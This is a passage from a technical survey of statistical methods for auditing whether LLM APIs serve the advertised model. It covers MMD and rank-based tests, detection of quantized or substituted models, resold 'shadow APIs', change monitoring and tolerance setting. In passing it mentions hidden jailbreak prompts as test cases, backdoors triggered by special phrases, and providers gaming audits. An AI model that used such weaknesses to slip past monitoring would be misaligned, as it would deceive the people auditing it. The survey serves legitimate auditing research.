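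A small MMD does not prove that two models' output distributions are close. Suppose the reference model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and the audited model answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. Each word is equally likely at each position under both models, so the Hamming MMD is zero, and collecting more replies doesn't help the test tell them apart. But the models have no reply in common, so their l1 distance is 2.

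Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the Hamming MMD can be zero for different distributions, and their simulations show a milder form of this problem. Given enough replies, other tests could reliably distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit weights, but the Hamming test's power rose only slowly as replies were added.

Some kernels give an MMD of zero only when P equals Q, but even with these, the MMD can be small when the l1 distance is large. With the identical-text kernel, the MMD is the sum of squared differences in probability. In the earlier example of a model that produces half of the reference's million texts, the MMD is one in a million, but the l1 distance is 1.

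### The audit of 31 Llama endpoints

Gao and colleagues tested four Llama models at nine providers. A provider can reasonably run Meta's weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, so the researchers rejected an API only if its replies differed from those of both versions. They compared characters instead of tokens, set the false alarm rate at 1%, and repeated each test ten times. An endpoint failed if at least half the repetitions rejected it. Even at the most expensive endpoint, each set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

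All four Perplexity endpoints and all four Amazon Bedrock endpoints failed, as did two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Some of the differences were large. The estimated MMD between Perplexity's Llama 3 8B and Meta's weights was 0.03, about the same as between Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

An endpoint can fail the test without being worse than the reference. The Llama 3.1 8B endpoint that failed at Fireworks solved 68% of a set of coding problems, compared with 67% for the 32-bit weights. Groq's version of the same model also failed, and it solved 26%.

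The 20 passes are much weaker evidence than the 11 failures. Gao and colleagues ran the same test on copies they had altered. It always rejected 4-bit weights, but it never rejected Llama 3 8B with 8-bit weights and rejected a watermarked version of that model only 12% of the time. A provider could have served either of these last two versions and passed. Some passes and failures were also close: Replicate's Llama 3 70B passed with a rejection rate of 48%, while Amazon's failed with 58%.

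### Ranking one API reply among local replies

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use the auditor's local copy of the reference more heavily. For each of 100 prompts, they take one reply from the API and 100 from the local copy. The test then works as follows:

1. At each position in a reply, rank the vocabulary by the reference's next-token probabilities and find the rank of the token that appears. The most likely token has rank 1.
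2. Average the logarithms of these ranks to get the reply's score.
3. Find the share of local replies with a lower score than the API's reply, breaking ties at random. This is the reply's percentile.
4. Check whether the 100 percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If P equals Q, the API's reply is just another draw from the reference, and every percentile is equally likely. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures departures from this. With the n percentiles sorted from r₁ to rₙ, it is

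ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ )²

For four prompts, the evenly spaced values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Percentiles of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give an ω² of about 0.02, while 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61. With many prompts, the cut-off for a 5% false alarm rate is about 0.46.

The test assumes that the auditor can run the reference with the API's decoding settings, and that a changed model produces different scores. In theory, a score that gives every text a different value would reveal any difference on a given prompt, but Zhu and colleagues consider this infeasible. They tried five simpler scores and chose the average log-rank because it best separated original from altered models.

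Combining percentiles across prompts can also hide differences. If a changed model's replies always fall in the upper half of the local scores on half of the prompts and in the lower half on the rest, the combined percentiles can still be uniform, even though the l1 distance is at least 1 on every prompt.

To measure power, Zhu and colleagues mixed an altered model's replies with the original's in every proportion from 0 to 100% and averaged the test's detection rate over the proportions. The l1 distance between the mixture and the original is proportional to the altered model's share, so the average reflects how well the test detects progressively smaller distances. A test that flags mixtures no more often than its 5% false alarm rate scores 0.05.

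| Change | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompt (six cases) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

If a test never detected a change below a certain proportion of altered replies and always detected it above that, a score of 0.39 would put the proportion at 61%. The rank-based test was also better at detecting completely different models and fine-tuned models, which it often detected within the first pass over 500 training examples.

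Both tests used 100 API replies, but the comparison somewhat favors the rank-based test, which used 10,000 local replies and 100 prompts. Model Equality Testing used only ten prompts, and Gao and colleagues found that their test gains power with more prompts.

The rank-based test rejected Llama 3.2 3B on the live APIs of Nebius and Novita in more than 95% of trials. For Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's API, Model Equality Testing rejected in every trial and the rank-based test in 19%. Zhu and colleagues traced the disagreement to a missing space at the start of each reply. After they restored it, Model Equality Testing rejected in 21% of trials. The original rejections were correct because the exact strings did differ, but the missing space would matter to few users. An auditor who doesn't care about such formatting differences can remove them from both sets of replies before testing.

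### Comparing ways to detect a substitute

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared several ways to detect a cheaper substitute, and found that most of them fail when the substitute is a quantized copy:

- **Text classifiers.** Networks trained on 10,000 texts per model version told 8-bit models from the originals with 49–52% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. Earlier work had reported about 98% for telling different models apart.
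- **Asking the model what it is.** Models gave at most their family and developer. Questions about size or precision got a correct answer less than 5% of the time.
- **Benchmarks.** Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.
- **Exact matching.** With the most likely token chosen at every step, API replies to 100 prompts never exactly matched the replies from a local copy, probably because of differences in hardware and software.
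- **Model Equality Testing.** It detected 8-bit versions of three small models less than 20% of the time. It did better on 70B models, but when only a fifth of the replies came from the 8-bit version, detection fell to about the false alarm rate.

The result for small models conflicts with the 79% that Gao and colleagues report for 8-bit Llama 3 8B. Different prompts could explain much of the gap, since Gao and colleagues' results vary widely by language.

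Cai and colleagues consider log-probabilities the strongest software-based evidence of which model an API is running, though these also shifted between software versions and GPU types. They see more promise in secure hardware that can certify which model it is running. In their trial, using this hardware reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load, but providers would have to adopt it.

### Resold access to closed models

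Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers, and audited eight models at each of three services. They used the official APIs as references, so they had only samples from Q.

They first used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends selected prompts and finds the known model whose replies are most similar. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

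Zhang and colleagues then applied Model Equality Testing to replies on up to four benchmarks per endpoint. The test rejected equality in 40 of 66 comparisons. If every endpoint were faithful, a 5% false alarm rate would produce about three rejections. The rejections alone don't identify their cause.

To measure error rates, they also built six endpoints whose models they knew. Model Equality Testing rejected endpoints that served the claimed model 4.67% of the time and missed 18.67% of substitutions. The substitutions were large. In one, GLM-4-9B replaced GPT-5, and the test missed it in 18% of trials.

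The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show how much a pass depends on the prompts. The model's fingerprint matched at all three services, and it passed Model Equality Testing on competition mathematics problems at each of them. But its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through the official API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short. They warn that a pass does not guarantee that a service is running the model faithfully, but some resellers now display "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages.

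### Detecting changes from the first token

Monitoring an API every hour requires a much cheaper test. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the prompt "x" and read the log-probabilities the API returns for possible first tokens of the reply. They average each token's log-probability within each of two periods. The test statistic S is the mean absolute difference between the two periods' averages, and they set the cut-off by shuffling readings between the periods.

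The method was tested on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models, using ten readings per side. Its AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.67 for Model Equality Testing, and it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146.

They then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. No provider confirmed a specific change, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

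The live monitoring used a different rule, reporting a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The first condition filters out small shifts, but S does not measure l1 distance. Suppose the API lists 20 tokens, one with probability 0.999 and the rest sharing 0.001. If the 19 rare tokens become three times less likely, S is 1.04, but the l1 distance is only 0.0013. If instead the top token falls from 0.89 to 0.49 and the second rises from 0.10 to 0.50, the l1 distance is 0.8, but S is only 0.11.

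In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) test APIs that don't return log-probabilities. They look for prompts on which the top two candidates for the first output token are almost tied. At temperature zero the server returns the highest-scoring token, so a tiny change to the model can change which token it returns. They find such prompts by sending thousands of short inputs three times each and keeping those that get different answers. Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and fluctuations in the server's arithmetic make near-ties behave like exact ones. About three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one such prompt.

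Low temperature greatly magnifies a small change in the scores of tied tokens. If two tokens start with equal scores and one gains 0.01, the l1 distance between the old and new output distributions is 0.005 at temperature 1 but almost 1 at temperature 0.001. This makes the test sensitive, but a large distance at temperature zero, on a prompt where the top tokens are tied, implies little about the distance on ordinary prompts at the temperature people use.

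The test compares three new replies to each of five tied prompts with 50 stored replies, and averages the TV distances between the observed frequencies. On altered open models it had an AUROC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year, while Model Equality Testing reached 0.88 for $67. In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the researchers reported a change when the average TV distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. They found eight changes. The provider Together AI had publicly announced one of them, the replacement of a 7B Mistral model with a different 14B model.

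### How these tests compare with the two-threshold standard

All of these tests have an accept threshold of zero, so their stated false alarm rates hold only when P equals Q exactly. Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two types of GPU and tested at the 5% level. The rank-based test rejected 6–9% of the time, and Model Equality Testing 8–14%. If the small differences between GPUs are real, these rates would rise with more replies. Cai and colleagues raise the same objection, noting that different serving software can produce a large MMD even for the same model at a reputable provider. Gao and colleagues partly address this by accepting two precisions, but that adds only one more acceptable distribution, not every distribution within some distance.

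None of the tests guarantees rejection at any l1 distance. As the examples above show, the Hamming and rank-based tests can miss large differences however many replies the auditor collects. A first-token test can't detect a change that affects only later tokens. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this but argue that such changes are rare, because most updates alter the model's parameters and so affect the first token too.

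The case for these tests therefore rests on experiments, in which they detect many of the changes that providers are likely to make, at a cost auditors can afford. A test with a worst-case guarantee over long replies would need an impossible number of samples, so it is reasonable to give up that guarantee. But the measured detection rates apply only to the changes, models and prompts in each experiment, and only if the provider treats audit queries like any others, which a dishonest provider may not do.

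Chauvin and colleagues also don't want any tolerance. In their 2025 paper, they argue that providers should disclose any systematic change because it can affect applications and the reproducibility of research. They see their method as a cheap way to flag changes for closer investigation. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin writes that small changes are fine as long as providers disclose them, so that users can check their own applications.

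This is a good argument for a test whose only purpose is to find undisclosed changes. It works less well when a rejection is meant to show that a provider has cheated, because honest providers' servers also differ slightly. Even the monitoring studies used cut-offs of 1.0 for S and 0.5 for TV to avoid reporting every small shift. These cut-offs act as informal tolerances, but neither guarantees anything about the l1 distance between the output distributions that users see.

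## Tests with a tolerance on scored behaviour and on short answers

Testing with a tolerance becomes practical when an auditor compares something simpler than whole texts. The auditor can score each reply, for example for toxicity, and compare the two models' distributions of scores, or ask questions that have only a few possible answers. As with any grouping of texts, a large distance between the scores or answers is evidence that the full output distributions are far apart, but a small distance is evidence only that the scores or answers are close.

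### Betting on a behavior score

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for developers and regulators who want to know whether a model still behaves as it did when they evaluated it. The auditor sends each prompt to both the earlier and the current model, and a scoring function scores each reply from 0 to 1. To score toxicity, the researchers used Perspective API, a classifier that estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic.

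The test measures the difference between the two distributions of scores by what the paper calls the neural net distance:

D = the largest possible value of E[φ(b)] − E[φ(b′)]

Here b and b′ are the scores of the earlier and the current model's replies. The function φ can be any function that a certain small neural network can compute and whose values stay between −q and q, for some q below 1/2. D is therefore at most q times the l1 distance between the score distributions. Since q is below 1/2, a D above 0.05 implies an l1 distance above 0.1. A small D does not imply a small l1 distance, because the network may be unable to compute the function that best separates the scores.

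The auditor chooses a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable value of D. Any model within an l1 distance of 2ε meets this condition. The test then bets on each prompt in turn, like the betting tests described earlier:

1. Start with a wealth of 1 and an untrained network φ.
2. Send the next prompt to both models and score their replies.
3. Multiply the wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).
4. Reject if the wealth has reached 20.
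5. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far, so that it makes better bets, and return to step 2.

If D is at most ε, the numerator in step 3 averages at most 1 + ε. Since exp(ε) is at least 1 + ε, the wealth doesn't grow on average, however the network bets. As in the earlier betting tests, the false alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, no matter when the auditor stops.

Dividing the wealth by exp(ε) at each prompt makes rejection harder. With ε = 0.0038, the smallest positive tolerance in the experiments, this reduces the wealth by a factor of about 45 over 1,000 prompts, so the bets must multiply it by about 900 to cause a rejection.

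A larger tolerance can keep the test from rejecting even when D is well above ε. Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually rejects every model with D above ε if the network learns to make the wealth grow, but sometimes no network can. Suppose the score is always 0 or 1, and the share of replies scoring 1 rises from 45% to 55% on every prompt. D is almost 0.1, but wins and losses mostly cancel, so the best bets increase the wealth by only about 1% per prompt. With ε = 0.05, the division reduces the wealth by about 5% per prompt, so it shrinks overall. D would have to reach about 0.23 for the wealth to grow.

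Like other betting tests with no rule for accepting, this one can never certify that the models are close. If it runs for a long time without rejecting, the models may be close or the bets may be too weak.

### Results on toxicity and translation

Richter and colleagues first ran the test with no tolerance. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma and Mistral on unsafe replies and saved ten versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared each original model with itself on up to 4,000 prompts, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. A standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, repeated after every batch of prompts, gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models. With only 24 runs per model, that is two false alarms each, compared with one or none for the betting test.

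For the tolerant test, they based ε on changes they considered acceptable. They set it to 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as coding and grammar, and all five fine-tuned models became more toxic. At this tolerance, the test detected every fine-tuned model in all 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. As they raised ε towards a model's estimated distance from the original, the detection rate fell to near zero.

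These distances are estimated from how much the network gains per prompt. For two of the versions trained on unsafe replies, the estimates kept rising until the researchers ran out of data, so a tolerance set this way depends on how much data the auditor uses to set it.

In the translation experiment, the score was BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The researchers set ε to 0.0072, the estimated effect of adding worked examples to Llama 3 8B's prompt. They compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model whose average BLEU was 0.297, compared with 0.168 for Llama 3. The test detected the difference in nearly all of the 32 runs after 100 prompts.

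Adding examples affected Llama 3 70B much more, which raised the tolerance to 0.0604. The test then failed to distinguish that model from Aya-23-35B in any of ten runs of up to 600 prompts, although their average scores were 0.079 and 0.123. The bets would have had to gain more than 6% per prompt to keep the wealth from shrinking, so this failure doesn't show that the distance was within the tolerance.

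Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a special phrase triggers. It also needs a scoring function, and nobody has a reliable one for behaviors such as deception.

### A question with five answers

When there are few outcomes, a test that can accept as well as reject needs few enough samples to be practical. An auditor could sort toxicity scores into five bands, or ask a question with five options. Suppose the auditor knows Q exactly and collects 4,000 answers, with an accept threshold of 0.1, a reject threshold of 0.2 and a failure probability of 5%.

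| Option | Q | Answers | Observed frequency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1,320 | 0.330 | 0.030 |
| B | 0.25 | 1,040 | 0.260 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.20 | 760 | 0.190 | 0.010 |
| D | 0.15 | 540 | 0.135 | 0.015 |
| E | 0.10 | 340 | 0.085 | 0.015 |

The differences add up to an estimated l1 distance, S, of 0.08. The true distance, d, is twice the difference between P and Q on one particular set of options, namely those that are more likely under P. The auditor doesn't know which set this is, but S is at least twice the observed difference on it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed frequency of a fixed set falls short of its probability by t or more with probability at most exp(−2Nt²). Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

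d ≤ S + √(2 ln(20)/N) = S + 2.45/√N

The lower bound must allow for a chance difference on any set of options. Five options have 32 subsets, and 30 of them are neither empty nor complete, so the failure probability is up to 30 times as large:

d ≥ S − √(2 ln(600)/N) = S − 3.58/√N

For the 4,000 answers in the table, the upper bound is 0.119 and the lower bound is 0.023. The auditor can accept because the upper bound is below 0.2.

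To guarantee a correct verdict in both cases, the two margins must fit between the thresholds:

(3.58 + 2.45)/√N ≤ 0.2 − 0.1

This requires about 3,630 answers. The auditor accepts if S is below 0.159, which is slightly above the midpoint because chance differences tend to make S too high. These bounds are conservative, but any test needs at least about 1,080 answers. In the hardest cases, the task is as difficult as distinguishing a coin that lands heads 47.5% of the time from one that lands heads 52.5% of the time.

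With k options, 2^k − 2 replaces the 30, and the required number of answers grows slowly at first:

| Options | Answers for l1 thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,670 |
| 5 | 3,630 |
| 20 | 6,810 |
| 100 | 20,900 |

If Q is estimated from a survey, even an auditor who knew P exactly would need 3,630 respondents for the same guarantee. If both distributions are estimated from samples of equal size, each sample needs about 7,260 answers.

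### Distances from human survey answers

Several studies measure how far models' answers are from those of human survey respondents, usually as a TV distance averaged over many questions. They use two distributions for the model. One is P, the distribution of the answers it gives. The other is a stated distribution, the percentages it writes when asked how a group of people would answer.

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) asked five models to answer as members of groups such as Democrats or women. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) asked GPT-4o 100 five-option questions, each with 100 descriptions of imaginary respondents. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) had models reply in their own words, as if in an interview,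 and used another model to sort the replies into four options.

| Study and model | TV, answers given | TV, stated distribution | TV, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meister and colleagues, GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.229 | 0.363 |
| Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.22 | – |
| Grief-Albert and colleagues, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 0.427 | 0.185 | 0.271 |

In both studies that report the comparison, giving every option an equal share matches the human answers more closely than the model's answers do, mainly because the models concentrate on one option. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same question 50 times with the same imaginary respondent, it gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. The version of Olmo without instruction tuning varied its answers more and scored 0.274, about as good as equal shares.

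Stated distributions are closer, but still not very close. The best result in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study was 0.142, from Claude Opus 4.6. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 models with human answers from 20 datasets, on a scale where giving every answer an equal share scores 0 and a perfect match scores 100. It used stated distributions for instruction-tuned models and token probabilities for the others. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

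A stated distribution close to the human one is weak evidence of how the model itself will answer. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found an average TV distance of 0.288 between stated and human distributions across six models and three surveys, but the option with the largest stated share was the model's own most likely answer only 71.6% of the time. A weighted mixture of the stated distribution and the model's own answer distribution raised this agreement to 95.6%, but it also raised the TV distance from the human distribution to 0.338, and the model doesn't draw its answers from the mixture.

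The smallest of these averages is 0.142 in TV, which is 0.284 in l1. Even at that distance, a model answering a five-option question would be well beyond the reject threshold of 0.2 used above, although the distance on some questions may be much smaller than the average.

### Sampling from a requested distribution

A prompt can also specify Q directly. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it answered A in all 200 calls. With 95% confidence, its probability of answering A is at least 0.985, so its l1 distance from Q is at least 0.57. Across five tasks of this kind, the average TV distance was 0.52 when the model gave one answer per call and 0.03 when it described the distribution in a single call.

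In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini models to act as a security agent and inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability. In 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70.0% of the time, B 29.7%, and the other two 0.3% combined. The TV distance from the requested distribution is about 0.50. An attacker who noticed the pattern could avoid inspection 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the model had followed the instruction.

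*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports similar failures for 11 models and 15 distributions. When each number came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution. The tests check for exact equality, so a failure doesn't show how large the distance is.

Instruction tuning seems to make the problem worse. Jang and colleagues compared three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after tuning. The average TV distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. Further training can partly reverse this. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model for outcomes it produced too rarely and penalized it for those it produced too often. On multiple-choice opinion questions that stated the desired shares, the training removed at least 80% of the error.

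Arabi and colleagues report "excess TV", which is the observed TV distance minus the average a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. The correction makes results with different sample sizes easier to compare, but it can understate an imperfect sampler's distance. For example, GPT-4o gave the same answer 200 times, so its observed TV distance from the 70/30 target is 0.30. A perfect sampler would average about 0.03, so GPT-4o's excess TV is 0.27, even though chance added almost nothing to its observed distance.

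The wording of the request also affects the result. Gu and colleagues asked for a random choice among "left, right, up, down, fire", and the model favored "up". When they listed "up" and "down" first, it favored "left" and "right". *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) had models write a random string and then derive their choice from it. This brought the most capable models close to the requested probabilities, so a model that fails with a plain request may pass with this one.

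## Choosing the tolerance: how far apart honest copies of a model are

Price and colleagues measured a TV distance of 0.586 (1.17 in l1) between the output distributions of vLLM and SGLang on 500-token texts, even though both programs ran the same weights with the same sampling settings. A test that accepts below 0.1 and rejects above 0.3 in TV would reject the claim that one program is a copy of the other. An auditor therefore needs to know how much honest copies differ before choosing a tolerance.

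### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Computers round after every arithmetic operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the total is 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added together first, but exactly 1 if they are added to 1 one at a time, because each sum rounds back to 1.

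The order of addition depends on how busy the server is, because GPU routines split long sums into blocks and the split can change with the number of requests in the batch. According to Willison (2025), Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines' *Connectionism*, September 2025) found that the varying batch size is the main cause of nondeterminism. It also found that the calculation usually contains no additions whose order depends on which parallel part of the GPU finishes first, and so argued against a common earlier explanation, that these parts finish in an unpredictable order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes 50 trials in which SGLang gave three or four different outputs for one prompt as the batch size varied, and up to 18 for another.

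Hardware and numerical precision also affect a model's outputs. Yuan and colleagues ran models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always taking the most likely token. Across these combinations, one 7B reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in BF16 and didn't vary in 32-bit arithmetic. In one pair of BF16 runs, the probability of "know" after identical text was 49.75% in the first run and 46.64% in the second, while the probability of "have" was 43.91% and 46.65%. The TV distance between the two next-token distributions is about 0.03.

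Small score changes shift probabilities most at near-ties like this one. If a token has probability p, raising its score by 0.01 raises p by about 0.01 × p(1 − p), which is 0.0025 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0001 at p = 0.01. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern on four types of GPU. The fluctuations grew with batch size but were similar for models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

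Truncation can magnify a tiny difference between servers. If a token ranks 20th on one server and 21st on another, and both sample from the top 20, only the first server can produce it.

P averages over these fluctuations, so two servers that fluctuate in the same way have the same output distribution. The distance between their output distributions is nonzero when the averages differ, for example because one usually runs larger batches or uses a different implementation of attention.

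### The vLLM and SGLang comparison

Price and colleagues ran Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, in BF16 on both programs. Each program generated 512 texts in one batch, sampling from the top 20 tokens at temperature 1, in reply to "Tell me a story about a robot learning to paint." Every text was 500 tokens long. The researchers then had both programs regenerate all the texts, as described earlier, to get each text's probability under each program.

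The estimated TV distance was 0.586. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sampling error is at most about 0.04 with 95% confidence. Someone who saw one of these stories and knew its probability under both programs could name the program that generated it 79% of the time.

About half of the distance, 0.29, comes from texts that contain a token that one program excluded from its top 20. That program could never have written the text, so the text gets the maximum score of 1 even if the programs agree on the other 499 tokens. The share of such texts depends strongly on the number of candidates:

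| Candidates per token | TV | From texts with an excluded token | From other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The total was still falling at 100 candidates, so these figures don't show what the distance would be without truncation.

The rest of the distance comes from small differences in token probabilities. When neither program excluded the token, the two log-probabilities typically differed by about 0.05. If these differences are independent, they add up over 500 tokens to about 0.05 × √500, or 1.1, so one program typically gives a text about three times the probability the other does.

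The distance also depends on the prompt, ranging across six prompts from 0.37 for a coding task to 0.59 for the story. Code is more predictable, with an average token probability of 0.70, compared with 0.54 for the story. On both prompts, the typical difference in log-probability for a token of probability p was about 0.09 × (1 − p), so the programs' log-probabilities differed less for predictable tokens. This could explain the smaller distance on code, but Price and colleagues call the explanation suggestive because they checked it on only two prompts.

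A separate run with 2,000-token texts gave a distance of 0.54 over the first 500 tokens and 0.68 over the full length. The 0.68 isn't a reliable guide to how distance grows with length, because part of it comes from a batching mismatch within SGLang and not from a difference between the programs. SGLang reserves memory for the full length in advance, and 512 texts of 2,000 tokens didn't fit on the GPU, so it ran smaller batches. These batches differed between writing and scoring, and SGLang gave zero probability to 52% of its own texts.

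Price and colleagues also rescored the original 500-token texts in batches of 256 and 1,024, which gave values of 0.363 and 0.423. The programs had written those texts in batches of 512, so these values are not TV distances between the programs at the new batch sizes. To measure those distances, the programs would have to write new texts at each batch size. The rescoring also used the top 100 candidates instead of the top 20, which may explain some of the drop from 0.586. Both new values used the top 100, so the gap between them shows that the scoring batch size affects the result.

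Using the built-in scoring functions changed the estimated distance only from 0.586 to 0.550, even though SGLang's function gave zero probability to 37% of SGLang's own texts. The change was small because the functions also understated the smaller differences in probability. An auditor therefore can't take a plausible distance as a sign that the scoring is correct.

### The self-noise floor

The self-noise floor is the distance that noisy readings produce when an auditor compares a model with an independent copy of itself.

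The floor can be large. vLLM had a relative error of 1.9% in batches of 256. If the errors are independent, two sets of readings for a 500-token text typically differ by 0.019 × √1,000, or 0.6, in the text's log-probability. The average score is then about 0.23, even though the true distance is zero. Averaging 16 readings per token lowers the floor to about 0.06, and averaging 64 lowers it to about 0.03.

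In the original batches of 512, the relative error was about 0.03%, which gives a floor of about 0.004, so noise in the readings can't explain the distance of 0.586. An auditor who sets the accept threshold from single noisy readings would make the test more tolerant than honest copies require.

### How small differences add up over a text

Suppose that after any beginning, the next-token distributions of P and Q are at most t apart in TV. By the coupling argument used earlier, one can generate a text from each model so that, as long as the texts have agreed so far, the next tokens agree with probability at least 1 − t. All L tokens then agree with probability at least (1 − t)^L, so

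TV over L tokens ≤ 1 − (1 − t)^L

| Largest TV per token | 50 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.99 | almost 1 |

A model reaches this limit if, at every position, it has probability t of producing a token that the reference excludes. Other differences add up much more slowly. For example, if the reference chooses between two tokens with probability 50% each and the model chooses one of them 50.1% of the time, the TV distance per token is also 0.001, but over 500 tokens it is only about 0.018, compared with 0.39 in the worst case. Because a per-token distance gives only an upper limit on the distance between whole replies, the auditor has to measure the distance at the length of the replies under test.

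### How far quantized copies are from the original

Published measurements of quantized models usually give distances per token. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, report an "expected acceptance rate", which is 1 minus the average TV distance per token. They treat a copy as practically indistinguishable from the original if this rate is at least 0.99. Their method achieved that with 5 to 6 bits per weight on average, instead of the usual 16. For example, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 5.59 bits per weight scored 0.994, an average TV distance of 0.006 per token.

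Helcig and colleagues kept benchmark scores within normal sampling variation under much heavier compression, with as few as 3.3 bits per weight on some models. Even 0.006 per token may be a large distance over a long reply. Over 500 tokens, the per-token distances add up to 3, which is above the maximum TV of 1, so the sum gives no useful bound on the distance between whole texts.

The typical log-probability difference of 0.05 between vLLM and SGLang corresponds to roughly 0.02 in TV per token, not counting the excluded tokens. Two honest programs may therefore differ more than an original model and a carefully quantized copy. The comparison is rough because the models, texts and sampling settings were different, but it suggests that a tolerance wide enough for both programs could also let a provider quantize the model without failing the test.

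*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compares the average per-token TV distance with the share of positions where the most likely token changed, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The ratio of this share to the TV distance had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. A TV distance of 0.01 per token therefore means that about one top choice in 100 changes when both models continue the same text. In later tests on new models, the ratio for two of them fell below 1 on code.

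KL divergence is harder to interpret. The copies that Felicio made by rounding weights to 4 bits had a median KL divergence of 0.108 per token. Under Felicio's conversion factors, this corresponds to 4% to 19% of top choices changing, depending on the model and the type of text. An auditor therefore needs measurements on the same model and similar texts to choose a TV tolerance from a published KL figure.

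Averages over tokens can also hide where the changes occur. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compares a 3-bit model with its BF16 original on mathematics problems. It reports that the two differed most where the quantized model wrote words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and barely differed on the tokens that carry out the calculation. Such words can change the direction of the rest of a reply.

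### What a tolerance permits

A tolerance that accepts honest copies also accepts every other model within the same distance. If a provider sends a random share w of requests to another model, R, and the rest to the reference, the distance shrinks in proportion to w, as in the mixtures described earlier:

TV(P, Q) = w × TV(R, Q) ≤ w

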